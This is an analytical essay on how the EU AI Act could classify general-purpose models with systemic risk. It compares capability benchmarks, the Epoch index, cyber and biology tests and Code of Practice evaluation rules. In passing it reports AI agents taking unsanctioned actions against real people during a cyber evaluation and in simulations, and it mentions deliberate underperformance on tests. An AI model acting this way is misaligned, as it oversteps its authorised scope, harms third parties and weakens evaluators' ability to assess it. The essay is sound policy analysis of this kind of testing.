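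Differences in evaluation set-up can easily change a model's classification. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings. A ten-point difference on that benchmark changes the formula's result by 0.33, more than the gap between GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro.

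The proposed protocol does not specify how long a reasoning model may spend on an answer, which can affect its score almost as much. According to LLM Reference's *GPQA* page, which records Epoch AI's test runs, Kimi K3 scored 85% on GPQA-diamond at its low effort setting and 93% at its maximum. That is a difference of 0.27 on the JRC scale.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the whole scheme every six months. The regulator would replace saturated benchmarks, raise the threshold as models improve, and revise the test instructions. As the threshold rises, older models could drop out of the upper tier, and Article 52 has no procedure for this. Each new set of benchmarks would also produce a new formula, so a score of 2.05 in one edition could not be compared with 2.05 in the next, and the regulator would have to test the reference model again. If every update required a delegated act,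 the three months in which the Parliament and the Council can object would take up half of each cycle.

### How stable the ranking is

To check whether the ranking depended on accidents in the data, Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data in several ways and compared each new ranking with the original. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

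| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 draws | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed, average of 100 draws | 0.81 |

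The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.91 means that about 23 of those pairs changed order. Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary and ask for a more rigorous one.

That conclusion is fair for the list as a whole. But classification depends on the few models near the threshold, and a high tau for the whole list gives their providers little assurance that those models are classified correctly. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o's 0.99. Four more correct answers out of 198 on GPQA-diamond would have put it above GPT-4o.

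Some of the scores are also unreliable. Llama 2 7B, a small and much older model, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. This is almost certainly either an error or a value that Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated because the real one was missing. Rows like this one and DeepSeek-R1's affect the weights as well as the ranking. In this dataset, the first component explains 69% of the variation, compared with nearly 80% in Ruan and colleagues' study, and the second explains another 18%.

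Hobbhahn and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind found between one and three main factors behind the scores, and that the result can change with the choice of models and benchmarks. They also acknowledge that nobody has fully demonstrated what the components mean. They therefore advise that any policy using the method be flexible enough to replace it when a better one comes along.

### The proposed benchmarks in 2026

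The formula's maximum score is 4.90, which a model would get with perfect scores on all four benchmarks (2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25). The best model in the study, OpenAI's o3-mini from January 2025, scored 3.11. A model with 90% on MMLU-Pro, 96% on GPQA-diamond, 98% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval would score 4.40, leaving only half a point for all further progress, compared with the 2.1 points between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

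Published scores for 2026 vary in quality and do not follow the JRC protocol, so they allow only a rough check of the benchmarks against the study's saturation rule.

**MMLU-Pro** is not saturated under the rule. The three highest results in Artificial Analysis' *MMLU-Pro Benchmark* are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%, though they come from two models, both released in late 2025. The tracking site AnotherWrapper lists Claude Fable 5.1 first in October 2026 with 92.4%, more than seven points below the ceiling.

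**GPQA-diamond** is not saturated either if the ceiling is 100%. LLM Reference lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4%, GPT-6 Astra at 95.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 95.6%. But the benchmark barely separates the leaders any more, because the top 25 entries on that list fall between 92.0% and 96.4%, a range of about nine questions. LabIndex, another tracking site, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that invalid questions lower the real ceiling to about 95%. All three leading models score above that, so the estimate may be slightly low, or the models may sometimes give the expected answer to a faulty question. If the regulator adopted the 95% ceiling, it would have to treat the benchmark as saturated and drop it.

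MATH-level-5 is harder to judge because the top score listed on CodeSOTA, 98.2%, is for the whole MATH collection, including the easier levels. In the JRC study's data, o3-mini had already reached 95.2% on level 5.

The top HumanEval scores in the same data were 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%, which is outside the one-point margin. Hobbhahn and colleagues still thought it plausible that by May 2025 the benchmark no longer meaningfully separated the leading models.

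The study has no scores for SWE-bench Verified or MLE-bench, so neither has a baseline under the study's protocol. On the 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, each task is worth two percentage points. The rule would therefore count the benchmark as saturated only if all three leading models solved every task.

The available scores thus do not show that any of the six benchmarks is saturated under the literal rule, although at least one is no longer much use for ranking the leading models. The rule's margin is too narrow. On GPQA-diamond, a model can miss at most one question and still come within a point of 100%, so two errors in the answer key could keep the benchmark officially unsaturated permanently. Testing whether a benchmark still separates the leading models would serve the rule's purpose better.

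The ceiling matters more when the reference model is stronger. With the threshold at GPT-4o, it does little harm, because even a nearly saturated benchmark can show that a model is well above 0.99. If the regulator raised the threshold towards the best models of 2026, whether a model was above it could depend on a few questions.

### A scale that can outlast its benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, calls the index "saturation-proof". The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Google DeepMind, which develops general-purpose models, funded the paper, and two DeepMind researchers are co-authors, but Epoch AI runs the index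 independently.

The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Suppose an older model scores 60% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 60% on a hard benchmark, and neither has taken the other's test. Their scores alone don't show which model is more capable. But if a third model took both and got 95% on the easy one and 15% on the hard one, its results show how much harder the second benchmark is, and therefore that the newer model is more capable. With enough overlaps like this, a statistical model can place every model and every benchmark on the same scale.

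Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores, and makes no assumptions about training compute or release dates. The units are arbitrary, so it fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

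The formula also shows how saturation works. ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should raise its ARC-AGI score from 25% to 72%. Improving from 160 to 170 would raise it only from about 96% to 99%. The JRC formula adds up the percentages, so it would treat the second improvement as much smaller. The ECI can measure the two improvements as equal if the models have also been tested on harder benchmarks.

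The fit can therefore keep a benchmark after the best models have mastered it. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. It includes old tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which can still separate weaker models, alongside very hard ones such as FrontierMath. Three of the six JRC benchmarks are on the list: GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also corrects scores for guessing and known error rates. It uses a model's best result across settings, whereas the JRC study would fix the settings in advance.

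This only partly solves the ceiling problem. The index has no maximum, but Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its corrected scores are between 0.1 and 0.9. The leading models score above 0.9 on GPQA-diamond even after the correction for guessing, so an index built from only the four benchmarks in the JRC formula would exclude them. Unless someone keeps producing difficult tests and running enough models on them, the scale loses precision at the top, where the Act needs it most.

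The scale is also least certain for new benchmarks. When hardly any model does well on a benchmark, the data contain little information about how hard it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Comparing scores also requires enough overlap between the results used to calculate them. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic runs its own version of the index with internal benchmarks, but too few results link the internal and public data for its scores to be comparable with Epoch AI's. A regulator therefore could not simply accept a figure that a provider calculated this way.

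Another difficulty for legal use is that the scale changes. Epoch AI refits the index when new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed. Researchers can tolerate this, but a provider just below the threshold could move into the upper tier because another developer released a model. The regulator could prevent this by freezing one edition for a fixed period, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose with their six-monthly updates.

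Ho and colleagues offer some evidence that the combined score measures something real. They compared it with models' time horizons, meaning how long a task can take a human and still be completed by the model at a given success rate. The combined score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of these time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

They also used the scale to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. This decline is the main weakness of a fixed compute threshold. Their central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year. If that is right, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP one year takes about 1.7 × 10^24 the next. But the range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50, because only three families of Llama models provided enough data.

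### What a single number leaves out

Both methods assume that one number can describe a model's capabilities. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. Some Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall score predicted and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Some Gemini models showed the reverse. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths, and which of two models ranks higher can depend on the benchmarks in the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would roughly double its influence on the result.

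Article 3 refers to capabilities in the plural, but it does not say whether a model has to match the most advanced models in all of them or only in some. Classifying models by a general score means assuming the first reading. Epoch AI notes that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

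The choice of benchmarks also limits which risks the score can reflect. Hobbhahn and colleagues exclude tests of specific failures and harmful tendencies from their set because they want to measure general ability. They also say coding benchmarks would not be effective for assessing biological capabilities. A model with unusual skill in biology but middling results elsewhere could stay below their threshold, and none of the six benchmarks would identify it.

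## The view that dangerous capabilities must be tested directly

Supporters of direct testing object to general scores mainly because a model can stay under the threshold and still be dangerous. The upper tier exists because of systemic risk, so a regulator needs to know whether a model could help someone carry out an attack or might itself act outside its instructions. The regulator can't learn either from a score in mathematics or programming.

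A general test can hide large differences even in technical skills. At its maximum effort setting, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is less than four points behind the leader on GPQA-diamond. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, found a much wider gap in cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 real software flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of them on average. A broader index might have separated these models better, but it would not have shown which of them could break into software.

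General scores are an even weaker guide to behaviour. UK AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Nobody could have predicted this from its examination results, which were equally consistent with the model following instructions more closely.

### The dual-trigger framework

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), another external study for the JRC, gives the fullest version of this view for EU purposes. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the proposal for a general capability score, presents safety benchmarks as a complement to that score. Under his dual-trigger framework, capability benchmarks would show whether a model is among the most advanced, while safety benchmarks would show its propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do.

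He does not quite settle how the two triggers combine. He finally recommends classifying models on a "combination" of them, which could mean that a model has to meet both. But he also describes safety benchmarks as a "propensity filter" that finds dangerous models whatever their general ability, and that only works if meeting one trigger is enough. Whether Article 51 allows classification on anything other than capability is a separate legal dispute.

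Vanschoren takes his four risks from the third draft of the Code of Practice, and the final version kept them.

| Risk | What it covers | State of the tests, according to Vanschoren |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems | Quite mature |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Making it easier to cause attacks or accidents with such materials | Several efforts under way |
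| Harmful manipulation | Distorting people's behaviour on a large scale | Early stage |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to oversee and control autonomous models | Early stage |

Thorough safety testing is expensive, so he proposes two tiers of tests.

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap set of capability benchmarks, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, possibly with simulated users. A model that stays below the capability threshold and raises no red flags is generally exempt from further testing, unless it is meant for a highly sensitive field.
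2. Models above the threshold take targeted tests for specific risks. So do models for high-risk uses such as medical diagnostics or critical infrastructure, whatever their general ability.

A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold and decide what counts as a red flag. Vanschoren would probably have the safety benchmarks updated every six months, like the capability benchmarks.

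The tiers save money but partly defeat the framework's purpose. Tier 1 has no dedicated test for cyber offence or CBRN risks, so a model with average general ability and exceptional knowledge of pathogens would not go on to further testing unless its developer intended it for a sensitive field. A malicious user could exploit that knowledge whatever the developer intended. Adding a short screen for both risks to tier 1 would close most of this gap.

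Tests of a model's propensities can also miss dangerous capabilities. AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how well models resist prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal responses in 12 hazard categories. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A developer can improve such a result by training the model to refuse, without removing any of the knowledge behind the answers. Since providers cannot rely on safeguards to contest a classification, a high refusal rate should count for little when a model is being classified. It should count for even less with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, people with access to a model's parameters can often reverse its refusal training easily.

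### What the popular benchmarks cover

A regulator could pick from existing benchmarks if these already covered the four risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do, using 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. Five are ones that leading developers use in their public reports, including MMLU (the older and larger relative of MMLU-Pro) and BBQ, a test of social bias. The sixth is Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very hard expert questions.

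They then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label each question with whichever of 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code it tested. To validate the labels, they compared them with human experts' labels on 597 questions. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Most labels were for propensities, mainly the tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. The capability labels were distributed as follows.

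| Capability | Questions | Share of capability labels |
|---|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 | 81.2% |
| Long-term planning and forecasting | 851 | 7.3% |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 5.5% |
| Controlling physical systems | 277 | 2.4% |
| Using tools, including computers | 191 | 1.6% |
| Learning new tasks | 169 | 1.4% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.3% |
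| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.1% |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 | 0.1% |
| Autonomy | 5 | less than 0.1% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Even the largest figure is misleading, because most of the questions labelled as testing several kinds of data only describe something visual in words, such as a diagram in a geometry problem. The labelling model makes too many errors for the smallest counts to be exact, but it would have had to miss thousands of questions to change the overall finding.

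Prandi and colleagues' totals for the four systemic risks should be treated with more caution, because the total for harmful manipulation consists almost entirely of questions on hallucination and bias. They put coverage of harmful manipulation at 88.2%, compared with 1.7% for CBRN risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. Only 642 questions test manipulation itself, and counting only those gives coverage of about 0.3%, as poor as for the other risks.

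The choice of benchmarks also explains part of the gap. Prandi and colleagues did not include confidential tests by outside evaluators in their six benchmarks. They also left out biosecurity tests from the organisation SecureBio, although they found that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. A zero in the table also doesn't mean that no test exists, since UK AISI had published RepliBench, a benchmark for autonomous replication, in spring 2025. But Prandi and colleagues do show that the benchmarks developers cite most often are nearly useless as evidence on the most severe risks.

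### What the EuroSafeAI index adds

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) starts from the four risks instead. Its Systemic Risk Index, hosted by the organisation EuroSafeAI, draws 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and covers 18 models. The September 2026 edition includes Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

They test each item in its original wording, in several rewordings, and inside an invented workplace scenario with documents and background. Only the altered versions count towards the score, because a model may have seen the originals in training. The index can then show a model's average result or its worst case, which is the average of its lowest score on each item.

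Using the worst case instead of the average lowers scores by 14 to 37 points out of 100, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 drops from 87.9 to 73.1, and Llama 3.1 8B from 72.4 to 35.8. Some fall is expected, since a minimum can never be higher than an average. The worst case is arguably more relevant to misuse, because an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

The index still does not measure dangerous capabilities directly. On average results, the small and fairly old Llama 3.1 8B looks safer than the much more capable DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 60.3. To account for such differences, Emmerson and colleagues let users combine the behaviour score with a capability score:

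Index score = behaviour^(1 − w) × (100 − capability)^w

The weight w runs from 0, where only behaviour counts, to 1, where only capability counts. If a hypothetical model A scores 85 for behaviour and 50 for capability, and a hypothetical model B scores 70 and 10, A looks safer at w = 0 (85 to 70), but B looks safer at w = 0.5 (79 to 65). Nothing in the Act determines the right weight. The capability figure also comes from Artificial Analysis' general index, so a model with one exceptional dangerous skill would again be hard to spot.

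The manipulation items are the least reliable. A human rater judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but only 67% of those on manipulation did. For simple rewordings of manipulation items, the figure was 50%, though each type of rewording had only eight pairs. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index is not a complete measure of systemic risk or of legal compliance, but in their survey of 21 users, only ten said they understood what the scores do not represent.

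### Question sets, task environments and human trials

A test can measure much less than what is needed to cause the harm it is meant to predict. A model may answer a factual question correctly without being able to act on the answer, and it may produce good advice that a beginner cannot use.

| Kind of test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether a model has relevant knowledge, or is willing to share it | Whether anyone could do something with the answer |
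| Task environment | Whether a model can complete a long task on its own | Whether it could do so against a real, defended target |
| Human trial | Whether access to a model makes people more successful | Whether the result holds for newer models or more skilled users |

UK AISI has gone furthest with task environments in cybersecurity. It also uses short exercises that test one skill at a time, and found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones. But a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines, so UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step path to full control. It estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete the path.

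In results from May 2026, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole path in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. By July, two models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average, while the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 reached steps 17 and 11. Kimi K3 completed the path once in ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

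These results are much closer to the harm than a quiz score, but the simulated attack is easier than a real one on a well-run company. The network contains a deliberate route to full control and has no defenders, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. When a model stops halfway, UK AISI cannot tell from the model's progress alone whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A regulator might treat these two failures differently, since better software around the model could fix the second.

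Models are also approaching the maximum score on the range, but harder tests exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any in the hardest group. Irregular, a security testing company, did this work with OpenAI, so the evidence is not fully independent.

In biology, a person usually has to do the physical work, so researchers need to test people. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, three of which formed the core sequence used as the trial's main measure.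 The models had no safety classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests.

Four people with AI access completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users did better on some parts, such as cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through most of the intermediate steps.

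This result does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rate was much lower, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also used models from mid-2025, several generations behind those of October 2026. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

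The trial is stronger evidence about question sets. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their performance on biology benchmarks, where leading models already outperformed experts, yet novices with access to them gained little. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Heavier AI use did not predict success in cell culture, and participants often struggled to get accurate answers to specialised questions. A provider that relies on question sets alone could therefore overestimate how much its model helps beginners. The overestimate may be smaller for experts, who can spot a wrong answer.

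Human trials are too slow for classification. Article 52 gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission. This trial ran for eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues published the results about six months after it ended. Trials like this are more useful for checking how far to trust the faster tests.

### The argument over ESM3

ESM3, a family of models that design proteins and predict their structure and function, is the standard example of a narrow model with a possibly serious risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3's providers should have to assess and reduce the danger of misuse. The paper focuses on the smallest version, which anyone can download.

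A general score would certainly miss ESM3, which works with protein data and does not communicate in human language, so it cannot be tested on MMLU-Pro or GPQA-diamond. But a better test alone would not bring it into the upper tier, because Chapter V applies only to general-purpose models.

Qureshi and colleagues think the Act leaves some room to treat ESM3 as a general-purpose model. Article 3 does not explain "significant generality", and ESM3 can perform several distinct tasks within protein science. Recital 98 treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also lists biological sequences as a type of input or output to consider when designating a model as having systemic risk.

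Each of these points has an answer. Recital 99's examples are models that generate text, audio, images or video, which suggests a much wider range of tasks than protein design. The reference to biological sequences makes sense for a general-purpose model that can also process them, so it need not mean legislators wanted to cover protein models. The Commission's guidelines tie generality to language because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and they give models of physical systems as an example of models that are not general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 does not seem to qualify under the guidelines.

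It may fail the compute criterion too. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version, well over the guidelines' 10^23. But they also say that it has 1.4 billion parameters and that its developer trained it on 771 billion tokens, and the standard formula then gives a much lower figure:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (7.71 × 10^11) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The higher number may be for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through a filtered online service. If so, the model anyone can download is far below the threshold.

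Researchers disagree about how dangerous ESM3 is. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier. They relied on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and did not test anyone's performance. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider current biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk. Direct tests could narrow this disagreement, and work on protein models has begun. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard in open-weight protein models, although later fine-tuning might undo it.

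The Commission could bring ESM3 into the upper tier by reading "general-purpose" more broadly and then designating the model, preferably after revising its guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term option. Legislators could also amend Article 51 so that a model need not be general-purpose to count as a systemic risk, which would be more secure but slow. The amendment fits the problem better, because a reading of "general-purpose" broad enough to include ESM3 could also include many harmless scientific models.

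ESM3 therefore clearly illustrates what general scores leave out, but it gives little reason to change the tests under Article 51. A language model with average overall scores and unusual skill in biology would give a better reason, since the Act clearly covers such a model and a direct test could change its classification.

### Cost, secrecy and the missing line

Cost is a weaker objection to automated tests than it first appears. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at its network simulation costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Ten attempts would cost around $850, within the $1,000 per benchmark that Hobbhahn and colleagues would accept for a general score. Building the simulation and paying experts to interpret the results cost more. Vanschoren suggests shared testing infrastructure, which would spread that expense over many providers. Sharing would reduce the cost of human trials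 less, because each new study needs its own participants and laboratory time.

Deciding how much of a dangerous-capability test to publish is harder. Publishing the test can give attackers useful information and lets developers train on the answers, but keeping it secret makes it difficult for a provider to check a result that puts its model in the upper tier. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample questions while a trusted body keeps the rest private, though the provider would still have to trust that body's scoring. AILuminate already mixes public and private prompts.

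The tests themselves can be dangerous. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI describes what appears to be the same evaluation and counts 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has since tightened security in its testing environment. The danger is a reason to leave the riskiest tests to a few well-equipped bodies, even if testing then takes longer.

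Validated tests are scarce, but the shortage is worse in some areas than in others. Cybersecurity has several kinds of usable test, while tests for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. Results in one area cannot replace tests in another, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. A regulator could start with cyber tests and add the others as they mature, but until then a model's classification would depend partly on which dangerous capabilities could be measured.

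Even a perfect test needs a threshold between acceptable and dangerous capabilities, and nobody has agreed on one. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to novices counts as meaningful, so experts could accept their estimate of a 1.4-fold increase and still disagree about what to do. Vanschoren would leave the threshold to his expert group, which would still have to resolve this disagreement.

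The Act's relative definition could avoid this problem for classification. A regulator could compare models on dangerous tasks, as it would on mathematics, and count those that match the leaders. That comparison would exclude Kimi K3, which is at step 17 while the leaders are at 28.5, even though UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

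## The view that the procedure matters more than the tool

A regulator needs tests that still separate the leading models, whether it compares them on dangerous tasks or on mathematics, and such tests rarely last long. HumanEval may have stopped separating them before the JRC published its study, and the leading models are already approaching the maximum score on UK AISI's network simulation. If "appropriate" in Article 51 referred to a list of named tests, the Commission would have to keep replacing them by delegated act.

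A list of tests also doesn't specify how to run them, which can matter as much as the choice of test. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked misleadingly low in the JRC study because of a token limit, not the questions. On the procedural view, an evaluation is appropriate if its designers chose tests that suit the question, brought out what the model can really do, recorded enough for others to repeat the work, and had someone independent check it. These requirements can stay the same even as the tests change.

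The most detailed EU rules of this kind are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Unlike the Act, the chapter's glossary defines "appropriate", as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The chapter gives examples of methods, such as question sets, benchmarks, human trials and simulations, but does not prescribe any particular test. It also requires some open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted.

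### Whether the Code can help to interpret Article 51

The chapter governs providers whose models are already classified as having systemic risk, and its glossary defines "model" that way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code adequately covers providers' obligations under Articles 53 and 55. They did not say the same of Article 51, so using the Code to interpret that article is an inference.

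The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests a way to test this view. It interprets another part of the Code by its wording, context and purpose. It also considers general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have a practical effect.

Article 51 gives the inference some support because it refers to "methodologies" as well as tools, and a methodology naturally includes how testers run a test. The Code's definition is also easy to adapt to classification, where a method would be appropriate if it were suitable and necessary for finding out whether a model matches the most advanced ones.

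The context mostly counts against this view. Article 55 requires protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and Article 51 does not, so a provider could argue that the legislators intended a lower standard for classification. However, the European Commission considers that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model. An evaluator can hardly assess either without letting the model work with tools, so at least that part of elicitation seems to belong in a designation.

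The purpose of Article 51 supports arguments on both sides. If any test result were accepted, a provider could stay out of the upper tier by testing its model badly, and the article would have little practical effect. But requiring every provider to carry out the full procedure would impose much of the upper tier's burden on companies that may not belong there. It would also be slow, since the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, twice the two-week limit for notification.

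The Code itself allows lighter methods in some cases. A provider can skip some duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which it must show partly by demonstrating that the new model scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark. This resembles the comparison in Article 51, but the Code treats each benchmark separately, whereas the JRC formula lets a high score on one offset a low score on another. The Code also allows routine checks during development that need not follow its full evaluation rules.

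So the inference works for some of the rules. If testing was invalid, impossible to repeat or done with too little effort, a comparison of capabilities based on it may be wrong, and such testing is hard to call appropriate under any article. Minimum testing times and compulsory outside evaluators are much harder to read into Article 51.

### Scientific rigour

Appendix 3 of the Code requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three qualities. The last column of the table draws on the glossary's examples of how to demonstrate each quality.

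| Quality | Meaning | What an assessor would ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | The result is as accurate as possible in the test setting, without errors of method | Sample sizes, repeated runs, statistical tests, checks that the model did not train on the test questions, full transcripts |
| External validity | The result is a usable guide to how the model behaves outside the test | A description of the test environment, its variety and the ways it differs from real use |
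| Reproducibility | Other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions | The data, code and settings, and the results of any outside attempt to repeat the work |

A confident claim can be unjustified simply because the sample is too small. In UK AISI's results from May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the 95% range for the true success rate is about 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. An assessor could conclude that both models can sometimes complete the attack, but not that Mythos Preview is better at it.

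Providers that follow the Code must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they release a model, though the Office may let them deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The report contains all the results that matter for systemic risk and explains how the provider ran and scored each test. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a provider from sending only its best transcripts, but five samples can easily miss a fault. If a fault spoiled one run in ten, five samples would miss it 59% of the time, whereas 50 would almost always include a spoiled run. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should for any test that affects a contested decision.

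A provider can show that its tests are reproducible without publishing them, by releasing the test data and code securely to the AI Office. This suits tests that would help attackers if they became public.

### Elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example by giving it better prompts, tools, more computing time or extra training. The Code requires at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, whether because the testers did not try hard enough or because the model deliberately underperformed.

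It also sets two specific minimum standards. The provider must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario it is testing. Its tests must also match the model's expected use, including the software and tools that the provider plans to connect to the model or others already connect to similar models. A company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent therefore can't rely on tests in which the model only answers questions.

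An assessor should first ask the provider who it thinks the attacker is. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. That description wasn't written for elicitation, but a provider could describe likely misusers in the same way. An assessor could then compare the misusers' resources with the test budget.

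If a model completes an attack in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries three times has only a 27% chance of seeing it succeed, while one who tries 20 times has an 88% chance. At UK AISI's estimate of about $85 per attempt, even €10,000 would pay for more than 100 attempts. A real target might notice the first few failures and shut the attacker out, so many attempts are more realistic in some scenarios than in others. The provider should explain why it chose a particular number of attempts.

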